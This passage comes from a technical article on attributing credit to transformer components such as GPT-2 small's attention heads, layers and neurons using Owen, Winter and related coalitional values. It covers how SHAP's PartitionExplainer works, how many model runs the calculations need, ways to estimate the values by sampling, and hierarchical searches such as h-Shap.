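The versions give different results when the groups are {A1, B} and {A2}. The larger group scores 1 without A2, so it receives the full credit whatever the weights. How A1 and B divide that credit depends partly on what B would earn if it represented the group alone. B and A2 would need each other, so with fixed weights of 2 for the larger group and 1 for A2, B would earn 2/3. B's final value is the average of 2/3, its contribution if it joins its group first, and 1, its contribution if it joins second. B therefore receives 5/6 and A1 receives 1/6. With relaxed weights, B and A2 count equally, which gives the Owen value again, 1/4 for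 A1 and 3/4 for B. The collective value gives A1 and B 1/2 each.

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga cite a result by Kalai and Samet that helps to decide whether a pair of duplicates should receive 2/3. Weighting groups by size gives each group the total its members would receive under the ordinary Shapley value in a modified game, where a group contributes only if all its members are on. If the network needed both A1 and A2, each of the three heads would receive 1/3 and the pair's total would be 2/3. But A1 and A2 are duplicates and either one is enough, so this result does not justify giving the pair 2/3.

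For groups in which any one member is enough, Kalai and Samet apply the same weights to the "dual" game, which scores a set of groups by how much the network loses when they are off. This gives the pair 1/3, its ordinary Shapley total. So the choice between 2/3 and 1/3 depends on how the members work together, not just on how many there are.

A larger weight doesn't always mean more credit. Suppose a head and an MLP block can each do the same job alone. Each has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1. If the head's weight is 64 and the block's is 3,072, the block bears 48/49 of the negative dividend and receives 1/49 in total, while the head receives 48/49.

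Dead components are a problem here too. In the game with X, Y and Z, adding the dead component Z to Y's group raises the group's share from 1/2 to 2/3, so an analyst could raise a group's credit in this game by adding heads that do nothing. Y receives all of this increase if the weights are fixed, but if they are relaxed, Z itself receives 1/12 because its presence gives Y's group more weight.

A component's size also depends on what is counted. An MLP block in GPT-2 small is 48 times as large as a head if we compare the block's neurons with the head's dimensions. It is only 24 times as large if we count weights, because a head has four matrices of 768 by 64 and the block has two of 768 by 3,072. Someone who wants to know how much each parameter contributes can calculate the Owen value first and then divide each group's total by its number of parameters, so that the measure of size doesn't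 affect how credit is divided between groups.

### Giving every coalition the same weight

The Banzhaf–Owen value keeps the coalitions in the Owen formula but changes their weights. With R, Q and S defined as in that formula,

BO(i) = Σ_R Σ_S [ 1 / 2^(m−1) ] × [ 1 / 2^(g−1) ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

This value is the average amount i adds when separate coin tosses decide whether each other group, and each other member of i's group, is on. It doesn't assume that players arrive in order. It gives up efficiency but satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two members of a group merge, the new player receives the sum of their two values.

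When the groups are layers, the coin tosses in the Banzhaf–Owen value rarely leave the network nearly complete. For any one layer in GPT-2 small, at least ten of the other eleven are on in only 0.6% of coalitions, whereas the Owen value gives these coalitions a total weight of 1/6. If the model performs at chance with several layers off, the Banzhaf–Owen value will be based almost entirely on networks that no longer work.

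It has another drawback, which *Symmetric Coalitional Binomial Semivalues* describes. The members' values need not add up to the group's own Banzhaf value in the game between groups, and two groups that contribute equally can receive different totals. Alonso-Meijide and Fiestras-Janeiro fixed both problems in *Modification of the Banzhaf value for games with a coalition structure* (2002). Their symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value uses coin tosses between groups and the Shapley weights within them:

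SB(i) = Σ_R Σ_S [ 1 / 2^(m−1) ] × [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

In the three-head example, the Banzhaf–Owen value and its symmetric version both equal the Owen value under the two groupings used so far, because all the weights coincide when there are two groups of at most two members each. If all three heads form one group, the Banzhaf–Owen value becomes the ordinary Banzhaf value, with a total of 5/4, and the symmetric version becomes the Shapley value, with a total of 1. If each head is its own group, the symmetric version also gives a total of 5/4, so it isn't efficient in general.

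### The rules compared

The table lists each head's value in the order shown at the top of the column. In the last column, X and Y are both necessary and Z has no effect.

| Rule | {A1, A2}, {B}: A1, A2, B | {A1, B}, {A2}: A1, A2, B | {X}, {Y, Z}: X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Aumann–Drèze | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two-step | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
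| Size, fixed weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 0, 5/6 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 |
| Size, relaxed weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/3, 7/12, 1/12 |
| Collective | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf–Owen, both versions | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

None of these rules gives A2 any credit when A1 and B are in a group together. But A1's share ranges from 1/6 to 1/2 depending on the rule, even when the groups stay the same, so anyone who reports such values should name both the rule and the groups.

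### Matching the rule to the question

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) offers a guide to choosing among such rules for explaining a model's output by its inputs. It recommends deciding what the players are before deciding which properties the scores should have. It covers the Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values, the loss from removing one player, and scores that depend only on how many players are on. The same distinctions apply to components. The last three rows below are not in the guide but follow from the definitions above.

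| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What does each component add, averaged over all orders? | Shapley value |
| How much does each group contribute, and how much of that comes from each member? | Owen value |
| How much does each group contribute as a unit? | Shapley value with groups as players |
| What happens if I remove this component from the intact network? | Loss from removing it alone |
| What does a component add if every coalition is equally likely? | Banzhaf value |
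| How many components must be on before the network works? | Average gain at each coalition size |
| What can this circuit do with everything else off? | Aumann–Drèze value |
| How should a group's members share what it gains from working with others, if they share it equally? | Two-step value |
| How much credit should a group receive if it stands for many members that are all necessary? | Size-weighted value |

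Naudot and colleagues use a fraud detector to illustrate the choice between the second and third rows. A location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN (a service that hides the user's address) all suggest a suspicious login. Treating these three signals as one player measures their combined contribution, while the Owen value also shows which of them the model uses.

The fourth row is especially relevant to pruning because Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values can all have a different sign from the effect of removing a component. Naudot and colleagues give an example with three players in which the score is 1 if only the first player is on or only the other two are on, and 0 otherwise. Every Shapley value is 0, yet removing the first player from the full set raises the score from 0 to 1. The single-removal test, however, misses duplicates such as A1 and A2.

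The sixth row depends only on how many components are on. In the three-head example, switching on the first head adds nothing, the second adds 2/3 on average and the third adds 1/3. These gains could show whether a network's performance builds up gradually or appears only when most of its components are on, which is useful to know before choosing a rule that gives much weight to networks with about half their components on.

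Naudot and colleagues also warn against directly comparing scores from different groupings, because a new grouping changes the game between groups. A head's Owen value can rise when the analyst regroups the network, even though the head has not become more useful.

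## Calculating the values for neurons, heads and layers

Owen suggested in 1977 that his value could also cover unions that contain closer-knit groups, as layers contain heads. Winter (1989) worked out this extension, known as the Winter value, in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*.

### Groups inside groups

A component's Winter value is the average value it adds over the orders in which the members of every group, at every level, join consecutively. If layers contain heads and heads contain neurons, one can draw such an order by shuffling the layers, then the heads inside each layer, then the neurons inside each head.

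In terms of dividends, d(T) starts at the top of the tree and splits equally at each branching, among the branches that contain at least one member of T. Besner (2018), in *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values*, gives the general formula, which amounts to

Win(i) = Σ d(T) / (b_1 × b_2 × … × b_L)

The sum runs over all sets T that contain i. The path from the whole network down to i passes through L branchings, and b_r is the number of branches at the r-th branching that contain a member of T. The result is the Shapley value when there are no groups (L = 1) and the Owen value when there is one level of groups (L = 2).

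This example has four neurons, where "neuron" means one dimension of a head's output. Neurons n1 and n2 are in one head, n3 is in another head of the same layer, and n4 is in a second layer. The network scores 1 if all four are on and 0 otherwise, so the full set has a dividend of 1 and every other set has a dividend of 0.

| Groups | Permitted orders | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
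| None | 24 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads | 12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Layers | 12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Heads inside layers | 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the dividend splits equally between the two layers, giving n4 1/2. The first layer's half splits equally between its two heads, giving n3 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 splits equally between n1 and n2, giving them 1/8 each. Averaging over the permitted orders gives the same result, because the neuron that joins last receives all the credit. Of the eight permitted orders, n4 is last in four, n3 in two, and n1 and n2 in one each.

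The first layer's total is 1/2 whether or not the analyst also groups its neurons by head. In general, adding a finer level never changes the totals of the groups above it. But a group's total can change when the analyst adds a coarser level above it. For example, the head containing n1 and n2 receives 1/3 when heads are the only groups, but 1/4 when the heads are also grouped by layer.

All four rows would stay the same if any one of the neurons were enough for a score of 1. The first neuron to join would then receive the credit, and reversing a permitted order always gives another permitted order. The extra level therefore doesn't help distinguish components that need each other from those that duplicate each other.

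### Counting the runs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Computing exact Shapley values without grouping the heads requires scoring all 2^144 (about 2.2 × 10^43) sets of heads.

Exact Owen values with layers as groups need only coalitions in which at most one layer is partly on:

- If no layer is partly on, each of the 12 layers is on or off, which gives 2^12 = 4,096 coalitions.
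- If one layer is partly on, there are 12 choices of layer, 2^12 − 2 = 4,094 ways to switch on some but not all of its heads, and 2^11 = 2,048 settings of the other layers. The product is 100,614,144.

The total is 100,618,240. The layer totals alone need only the first 4,096.

The model also has to run on every prompt for each coalition. With 30 prompts and hardware that processes 1,000 prompts a second, the layer totals would take two minutes and the exact Owen values would take 35 days. Calculating exact values for the heads of only one layer requires 2^12 × 2^11 = 8,388,608 coalitions, which would take about three days.

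More levels make the calculation much cheaper. Let C be the number of coalitions that a group with k parts requires, counting the group fully off and fully on. Then

C = 2^k + Σ 2^(k−1) × (C_part − 2)

where the sum runs over the k parts and C_part is the same count for one part, which is 2 for a single head. The first term covers coalitions in which every part is whole or off, and the sum covers those in which one part is partly on.

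| Calculation for 144 heads | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, no groups | 2.2 × 10^43 |
| Owen values, 12 layers of 12 heads | 100,618,240 |
| Winter values, 3 stages of 4 layers, with 3 clusters of 4 heads in each layer | 66,992 |
| Winter values, binary tree | 17,068 |
| Layer totals only | 4,096 |

The binary tree splits the 12 layers into two groups of six, each group of six into two groups of three, and each group of three into one layer and a pair. It then splits the heads in each layer the same way.

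Extra levels are necessary for neurons. Calculating exact Owen values for an MLP block with 3,072 neurons would require evaluating all 2^3,072 subsets of the block, even with the rest of the network fixed. A binary tree over the same neurons requires about 7 million coalitions. However, each level adds an assumption about which components belong together, and reducing the number of coalitions doesn't make an arbitrary split into groups of six and three more meaningful.

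### How PartitionExplainer works

SHAP, a software library for explaining models with Shapley values, can do this calculation on a binary tree, in which every group divides into exactly two. The function is called PartitionExplainer, and SHAP's *_partition.py* contains the code. It proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model with all players off and with all players on. The difference in score is the credit to be shared. It starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1.
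2. Take a group from the queue, along with the set of outside players that are already on. Make two new masks (lists of which players are on), one that adds the group's left half to those players and one that adds its right half. Run the model on both.
3. Calculate what each half adds with its sibling off and with its sibling on. Put these four changes in the queue, each with half the group's weight.
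4. Continue with the entry whose change in score, multiplied by its weight, is largest in absolute terms.
5. When an entry is a single player, add its weighted change to that player's credit.
6. When the budget runs out, leave each remaining entry's credit on its group. The default budget is 500 runs.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, who apply the same recursion to images, write it as a formula. Suppose group T divides into T1 and T2, player i is in T1, and the players in Q are already on. Then

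Ω(i; Q, T) = 1/2 × Ω(i; Q, T1) + 1/2 × Ω(i; Q ∪ T2, T1)

The two halves are the probabilities that T2 joins after T1 and before it.

In the three-head example with the tree {A1, B}, {A2}, the first two runs score 0 and 1. The next two switch on only {A1, B}, which scores 1, and only {A2}, which scores 0. A2 adds nothing whether the pair is off or on, so it receives 0. The pair adds 1 in both of its cases, each weighted 1/2, so it receives 1.

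The function then splits the pair twice. With A2 off, A1 and B each add 1 only if the other is on, so each receives 1/4. With A2 on, A1 adds nothing, while B adds 1 whether A1 is off or on and receives another 1/4 in each case. The totals are 1/4 for A1, 0 for A2 and 3/4 for B, the same as the Owen values.

If the budget ended after the first four runs, the full credit of 1 would stay on the pair {A1, B}. The function splits leftover credit equally among the group's members (Fulop, 2024, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*), so A1 and B would each receive 1/2, twice the correct value for A1.

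SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a guide to the function, describes leaving credit on groups as acceptable for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a contiguous chunk, but potentially undesirable for tables. Attention heads are more like the columns of a table, because heads 3 and 4 of a layer are neighbours only through how programmers number them. The tree over 144 heads needs 17,068 runs, so the default budget of 500 would leave much of the credit on groups of heads.

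### Why the cost is roughly quadratic

On a balanced tree, splitting a group produces four entries, each with half as many players. There is 1 group to split at the top, then 4, then 16, and so on for d = log2(n) levels. Each split takes two runs, so the number of runs after the first two is

2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(d−1)) = 2(4^d − 1)/3 = 2(n² − 1)/3

For 128 players this is 10,922. SHAP's progress bar assumes n(n − 1) runs, which is about half as many again.

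The result depends on the tree being balanced. If every split separates just one player from the rest, each split leaves two entries that are only one player smaller, and the total rises to 2^n, every possible coalition. The tree for the four neurons has this shape and needs all 16 coalitions. The natural nesting of heads by depth, with the first head inside the first two, the first two inside the first three, and so on, has it too, so for 144 heads it would require as many coalitions as having no groups at all.

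### The fixed-context shortcut

PartitionExplainer's fixed_context setting makes it follow only half of the entries. When set to 0, it measures each half of a group only with the other half off, and when set to 1, only with the other half on. The entries it follows keep their full weight. Each group is then split only once, so n players take 2n runs in total, or 288 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

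The gains of the two halves no longer add up to the group's gain. They differ by the interaction

I = v(both halves) − v(left half) − v(right half) + v(neither half)

where every term also includes the players already on. With siblings off, the halves' gains are too small by I, so the function adds I to the group itself. With siblings on, they are too large by I, so it subtracts I from the group. It then divides these amounts equally among the group's members.

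For the tree {A1, A2}, {B} with siblings off, neither half scores anything alone, so the whole credit of 1 stays at the top and the function splits it equally, giving each head 1/3. With siblings on, the pair and B each add 1, so the function subtracts 1 at the top, or 1/3 from each head. Inside the pair, neither A head adds anything while the other is on, so the function splits the pair's credit of 1 equally between them. A1 and A2 each receive 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and B receives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

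| Setting | Runs | {A1, A2}, {B}: A1, A2, B | {A1, B}, {A2}: A1, A2, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings off and on (full method) | 8 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 |
| Siblings off only | 6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Siblings on only | 6 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 0, 1 |

The values 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 match the Shapley values only by coincidence, as the last column shows. The errors can be worse with more levels. For the four neurons, grouped by head and layer, using only "siblings on" gives 5/12 to n3, 3/4 to n4 and −1/12 each to n1 and n2, even though the network needs both of them.

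Averaging the two shortcuts gives the correct values for the three heads under both trees. For the four neurons it gives 1/12, 1/12, 1/3 and 1/2, but the correct values are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The shortcut seems safe only where interactions are weak, which is hard to know before measuring them.

### A Winter value under Owen's name

The SHAP documentation states that PartitionExplainer's hierarchy "results in the Owen values from game theory". Fulop points out that the results are instead Winter values on a binary tree, and suggests that the mistake arose because game theorists often describe Winter values as recursive Owen values.

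Either half can come first at each of the binary tree's n − 1 branchings, so the tree permits 2^(n−1) orders. The Owen value allows the members of a group to join in any order, while a binary tree must divide a group of three or more into subgroups whose members also have to stay together. The two values agree in the three-head example because no group has more than two members.

Suppose a network needs all 12 heads of one layer and nothing else. With layers as groups, the Owen value gives each head 1/12. The binary tree for GPT-2 small splits the 12 heads into two groups of six, each six into two groups of three, and each three into a single head and a pair. It gives 1/8 to each of the four single heads and 1/16 to each of the other eight. The heads contribute equally, but some get twice as much credit because 12 is not a power of two.

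Fulop developed a method for trees with any number of branches, which was added to SHAP as CoalitionExplainer in version 0.48.0 in June 2025, according to the library's *Release notes* (2026). It can therefore calculate true Owen values for groupings such as 12 layers of 12 heads, which PartitionExplainer cannot. The user writes the groups as a nested dictionary. Each level takes on the order of 2^K runs, where K is the number of siblings. A release in October 2025 fixed how CoalitionExplainer builds the tree, so earlier versions are best avoided.

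SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* tests the new function on a model that predicts house prices from eight input features. The function reproduces the exact Shapley values when there are no groups, and PartitionExplainer's values when both use the same binary tree. It took 24.8 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the exact Shapley method, and 5.0 seconds, compared with 2.1 for PartitionExplainer. The demo uses PartitionExplainer, not the new function, for its two custom hierarchies, so it doesn't test the function on nested groups with more than two branches.

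Fulop also warns that the method uses a lot of memory on deep trees and cannot stop early. For the heads of GPT-2 small, just storing the 100 million masks at one byte per head would take 14.5 gigabytes.

In the same demo, the values from the binary tree are close to the exact Shapley values. SHAP's explanation is that the method measures each feature with all the others off and with all the others on, which bounds its credit. The three-head example disproves this bound, because A1 adds 0 in both cases but has a value of 1/4 with the groups {A1, A2} and {B}. Grouping affects credit only through interactions among three or more features, so a better explanation is that the housing model has few strong interactions of that kind.

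### What a mask over components needs

Both SHAP functions were built for input features. Each needs a model that takes a table of inputs, along with a "masker" that hides some of the columns, so neither can switch off an attention head.

An analyst can treat the on/off switches as SHAP's input. For GPT-2 small's attention heads, the input to explain is a row of 144 ones, and the background row, which supplies the values of hidden columns, is 144 zeros. SHAP then produces rows of ones and zeros. For each row, a function supplied by the analyst replaces the outputs of the heads marked 0, runs the prompts and returns the score.

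The replacement outputs should be fixed in advance, for example by storing each head's average output. If a switched-off head took its output from a new random input in every run, the same coalition would get a different score each time, and the algorithm would count this noise as credit. The function must recalculate later layers in every run. It can also return a separate score for each prompt, so one set of runs gives values for every prompt.

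The analyst also has to supply the tree. By default, SHAP clusters columns by how strongly they correlate in the background data, but columns of identical zeros have no correlations. PartitionExplainer takes the tree as a table with one row per merger, listing the two groups that merge, a distance and the number of players in the merged group. The distances should not be negative, because PartitionExplainer does not split a group with a negative distance.

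### Sampling permitted orders

When exact values are too expensive, one can average over a random sample of the permitted orders. Saavedra-Nieves, García-Jurado and Fiestras-Janeiro (2018), in *Estimation of the Owen Value Based on Sampling*, introduced a procedure of this kind for games in general. For network components it works like this:

1. Shuffle the groups.
2. Shuffle the members inside each group. If there are more levels, shuffle at each of them.
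3. Start with every component off and switch them on one at a time in the resulting order. Record how much the score changes at each step.
4. Repeat for r orders and average each component's changes.
5. Report each component's standard error, which is the standard deviation of its r changes divided by √r.

One order takes as many runs with groups as without. For 144 heads, it passes through 145 coalitions, but the first and last are the same in every order, so each order needs 143 new runs. A sample of 1,000 orders therefore takes 143,002 runs, about 0.14% of the number needed for the exact Owen values. Adding groups would not have shortened Dixit and colleagues' calculation for Mixtral.

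Grouping can increase the number of sampled orders needed for a given precision. In the three-head example, A1 adds 1 in a sixth of all orders, but in a quarter of the orders permitted by the groups {A1, A2} and {B}. After 100 sampled orders, the standard error of A1's estimated value is 0.037 without groups and 0.043 with them.

Groups do save runs if the analyst only wants values for the heads in one layer. The analyst shuffles the layers, switches on those that come before the chosen layer in the shuffled order, and then switches on its 12 heads one at a time, which takes 13 runs. Without groups, heads from other layers would fall between these 12, so measuring the same 12 heads could take 24 runs, two for each head.

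Running each order in reverse as well can reduce the error. In the three-head example with the groups {A1, A2} and {B}, B adds 1 in every order where it comes last and 0 in the reverse, so one pair gives its exact value of 1/2. With the same number of runs, pairing reduces the variance for A1 by a third. The standard errors should then come from the pair averages, because the two orders in a pair are not independent.

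Another option is stratified sampling, which draws coalitions separately for each combination of how many other layers are on and how many other heads in the same layer are on. In GPT-2 small, each head has 12 × 12 = 144 such combinations, all with the same weight in the Owen formula. This guarantees coverage of rare cases, such as a nearly complete network. However, each change requires two runs of its own, one with the head off and one with it on. Sampling every combination once for every head takes 41,472 runs, and the values need not add up to the full score, whereas values from complete orders always do.

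Sussek and Heindorf sampled the two stages of the Owen value separately for their input features. They drew l subsets of an event's features and estimated the event's Shapley value for each subset from k random samples, so the computation grows with k × l. For a network, one would draw subsets of a layer's heads and estimate w(S), the layer's value when only the heads in S represent it. Using the same random orders of the other layers for every subset would be sensible, because errors in w(S) would then partly cancel in comparisons between subsets.

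The standard error above covers only the choice of orders. If all the orders use the same 30 prompts, another 30 prompts could give quite different values. Drawing a new random batch of prompts for each order makes the standard error cover both sources of uncertainty, but requires two more runs per order. The exact layer totals, which take only 4,096 runs, can also be used to check the code. The sampled values of a layer's heads should add up to the layer's total to within the sampling error.

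### "Owen sampling" estimates the Shapley value

A method called Owen sampling does not estimate the Owen value. It is based on Owen's multilinear extension of 1972, which predates his work on groups. Suppose that each player other than i is on with probability q, independently of the rest, and let e_i(q) be the average amount that i then adds. Owen showed that the Shapley value is the average of e_i(q) over all values of q:

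φ(i) = ∫ e_i(q) dq, with q from 0 to 1

Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, turned this into a sampling method and named it after him. For evenly spaced values of q, the method switches each player on with probability q and measures what each player adds. A second version also uses the opposite of every coalition, with each player's on or off state reversed. In tests on the input features of small neural networks, the method was more accurate than sampling orders of players for the same number of samples.

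In the three-head example, A1 adds 1 if B is on and A2 is off, which has probability q(1 − q). Integrating this over q from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is A1's Shapley value. More samples bring the estimate closer to 1/6, not to the Owen value of 1/4.

The formula can be adapted to groups by using two probabilities. Each other group is on as a whole with probability p, and each other member of i's own group is on with probability q. For the groups {A1, A2} and {B}, A1 adds p(1 − q) on average, and averaging this over p and q gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value* notes that researchers have applied Owen's technique to many values besides Shapley's.

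The names are still confusing. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "Exact Owen" for exact Shapley values calculated with the multilinear extension. One can tell which value a method produces by checking whether it takes groups as input.

### When exact values are cheap

Besner (2020), in *Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms*, proves that the time to calculate exact Winter values for n players grows no faster than n^d × log n if no group has more than d parts and every group divides further at each level. This is practical only for small d. With 12 heads per layer, the exponent would be 12, so the groups would have to be smaller.

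Besner also discusses two values that need less computation because they leave out more of the interactions between distant parts of the tree. For a fixed d, the computation grows only with n × log n. But these values are poor choices for finding out which heads matter, because they give credit to players that add nothing to any coalition. In Besner's example, nine players share a score of 40, and one of them adds nothing. That player receives 0 under the Winter value, but 1.625 under the "nested Owen levels value" and 3.375 under the "nested Shapley levels value".

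Exact values also take little compute if only a limited number of known sets have non-zero dividends. If heads interact only in pairs, the scores of the empty set, the 144 single heads and the 10,296 pairs are enough, but the Owen values then equal the Shapley values, so grouping makes no difference. Including sets of three raises the total to 497,785 coalitions, and the two values can then differ. To check whether larger sets matter, one can add the measured dividends to the score with every head off and compare the sum with the score of the full network. A mismatch proves that they do, but a match could be due to dividends that cancel.

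Shapley values have a simple formula in some games. In "airport games", airlines share the cost of a runway that has to be long enough for the largest plane. The equivalent in a network would be heads that all do the same job, so that the score depends only on the best head that is on. Suppose three heads score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 alone. All three can provide the first 0.3 and share it equally, the better two share the next 0.3 equally, and the best head gets the last 0.3. Their Shapley values are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.55, and calculating them requires only the three single-head scores.

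The calculation is even simpler if the score counts only each head's direct effect on the output. With all later components and the final normalisation held at their usual values, the margin between two answers is a sum of one term per head. Every dividend of two or more heads is then zero, so each head's Shapley, Owen and Winter values all equal its term. But this score omits the effects that heads have through later layers, including those of most heads in the GPT-2 name circuit.

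*What Moved the Alarm Score?* (Takada and Shingaki, 2026) gives a fast, exact method for a case in which players can interact. The players are changes in an industrial system, such as a new relationship between two sensors, and the score is an alarm level. If every variable is a linear function of earlier ones plus noise, and the alarm is a quadratic function of the variables, the average alarm for a random coalition depends only on means and covariances. The method calculates these in causal order and combines them using Owen's multilinear extension. For d variables, the time grows with d^4 instead of exponentially, and a supplement describes a variant with Owen values. A transformer also computes its layers in a fixed order, but its attention and neurons are not linear, so the method would apply only to a linear approximation of the network.

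## Searching from layers down to heads and neurons

The methods so far calculate a value for every component, even if only a few matter. A search can skip most of the unimportant ones. It calculates the values of a few large groups, splits only the groups whose value passes a threshold, and repeats this on the resulting smaller groups. This assumes that an unimportant group has only unimportant members, which is a much safer assumption for regions of a picture than for layers of a network.

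### h-Shap

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) introduces h-Shap, a search of this kind for image classifiers. The players are regions of the image, not parts of the network.

1. Divide the image into four quadrants and run the classifier on all 16 combinations of them, filling hidden quadrants with average values from the training data. Calculate the quadrants' exact Shapley values.
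2. Discard every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold τ.
3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and play the same game inside it, with the rest of the image hidden.
4. Stop at regions of a chosen minimum size s. Give every pixel on the final list the same weight, so that the weights add up to 1.

The depth-first version searches one quadrant fully before moving to the next, and its threshold is a fixed number such as 0. The breadth-first version finishes each level before starting the next, so it can set the threshold relative to all the values at that level, for example at their 70th percentile. Some regions always pass a percentile threshold, so this version returns regions even if nothing in the image matters.

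With γ players in each game, n pixels and k relevant pixels, the search takes at most

2^γ × k × log_γ(n)

runs. Finding one relevant pixel in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 takes at most 16 × 1 × 10 = 160. Teneggi and colleagues also derive the expected number of regions the search visits. By their formula, if each of 64 features matters with probability 1/64, a search that halves the groups visits between six and seven of the 127 nodes in the tree on average. The advantage shrinks as more features matter.

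The guarantee depends on a strong assumption, that the classifier outputs 1 if at least one relevant pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. The k relevant pixels are then interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k. h-Shap recovers these values exactly if it searches down to single pixels. If it stops at regions of s pixels, the result is approximate, but its cosine similarity to the true values is at least 1/√s as long as k is no more than n/s, where n is the number of pixels in the image. For regions of four pixels, this lower bound is 1/2.

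h-Shap produces Shapley values rather than Owen values because it discards the values it calculated on the way down and weights every pixel in the final list equally. Suppose three pixels matter, two in one quadrant and one in another. h-Shap gives each pixel 1/3, whereas passing each quadrant's credit down to its pixels would give 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Teneggi and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that detect crosses among other shapes, malaria parasites in blood smears, and green traffic lights. It ran one to two orders of magnitude faster than other Shapley-based methods, and its lists matched the true objects better. All three tasks suit the assumption, because one object is enough for a positive label. The method still failed when the regions became much smaller than the object, since the classifier could not recognise a parasite from a five-by-five-pixel patch.

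### Successors

Later work on images has mostly changed the tree. Rashid and colleagues point out that a fixed grid may need many cuts to isolate an object, so they build the tree by merging neighbouring areas of similar colour. They also replace the threshold with a limit on the number of runs, as PartitionExplainer does.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, state that pruning a tree is safe only if no segment the model labels negative contains one it labels positive. Their method merges neighbouring segments with similar scores. On a set of 50 object categories, its explanations overlapped better with the objects' true outlines than h-Shap's did (0.34 against 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two nearly tied on another measure of accuracy, at 0.417 and 0.411, but h-Shap was faster, taking at most half a second per image against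 about two and a half seconds for their method.

Their proof that the merged segments meet the condition assumes that a segment's score is about the average of its parts' scores, which isn't guaranteed in a network. Two heads might each raise the score by 0.5 alone but interfere so much that together they add nothing. The pair would then fail the threshold even though each head would pass.

No published study appears to have run h-Shap on a network's own components, but some methods search networks in a similar order. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) first finds the attention heads that matter in models that process both images and text. It then looks for feed-forward neurons whose contribution drops when those heads are disrupted, and keeps the K highest-scoring neurons. This order follows the flow of information, whereas h-Shap's tree would need the neurons to be inside the heads.

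*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to learn on/off switches for blocks, heads and neurons at the same time, instead of working from the top down. Every switch left on adds a penalty. On GPT-2's name task, the method switched off half of the MLP blocks and 73.6% of the neurons in the MLPs' first layers. If that figure includes every neuron in the discarded blocks, about 47% of the neurons in the remaining blocks were off too. So important blocks contain many unimportant neurons, which is a good reason to search inside them. This result doesn't show whether unimportant blocks contain important neurons, because the method automatically switches off every neuron in a discarded block.

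### A run count for GPT-2 small

We can reuse the tree with three stages of four layers and three clusters of four heads in each layer to search GPT-2 small's attention heads. We keep the MLP blocks on throughout. Suppose five heads matter, each in a different layer, and four of the 64 dimensions matter in each of those heads.

| Players in the game | Games, at most | Runs per game | Total runs |
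|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stages | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 layers of a stage | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 clusters of a layer | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 4 heads of a cluster | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 blocks of 16 dimensions | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 blocks of 4 dimensions | 20 | 16 | 320 |
| 4 single dimensions | 20 | 16 | 320 |

The search for heads takes at most 176 runs, while computing all the exact Winter values on the same tree takes 66,992. Continuing the search down to single dimensions brings its total to 896 runs. A block has 3,072 MLP neurons, or 3 × 4^5, so one game with three players and five games with four players can isolate a single neuron in 88 runs.

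These counts assume that the search makes no mistakes. Its first games are the most likely to mislead it, because they switch off all the heads in four or eight layers at once, which may leave little of the network working.

h-Shap masks everything outside the group being split, which works for images because a classifier can still recognise a traffic light when the rest of the street is grey. This choice needs rethinking for networks, since a layer will usually do nothing useful with every other layer off. The natural alternative is to keep the outside components on, but then a component can look unimportant because a duplicate outside the group does the same job.

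### Heads that cancel

Suppose a layer has one head that raises the score by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3, regardless of which other components are on. The layer's value is 0, so the search discards it at any threshold without examining its heads, even though their Owen values would be 0.3 and −0.3. h-Shap's rule also discards a layer whose heads lower the score overall, because it keeps only values above the threshold. A search for harmful heads should therefore at least compare absolute values with the threshold.

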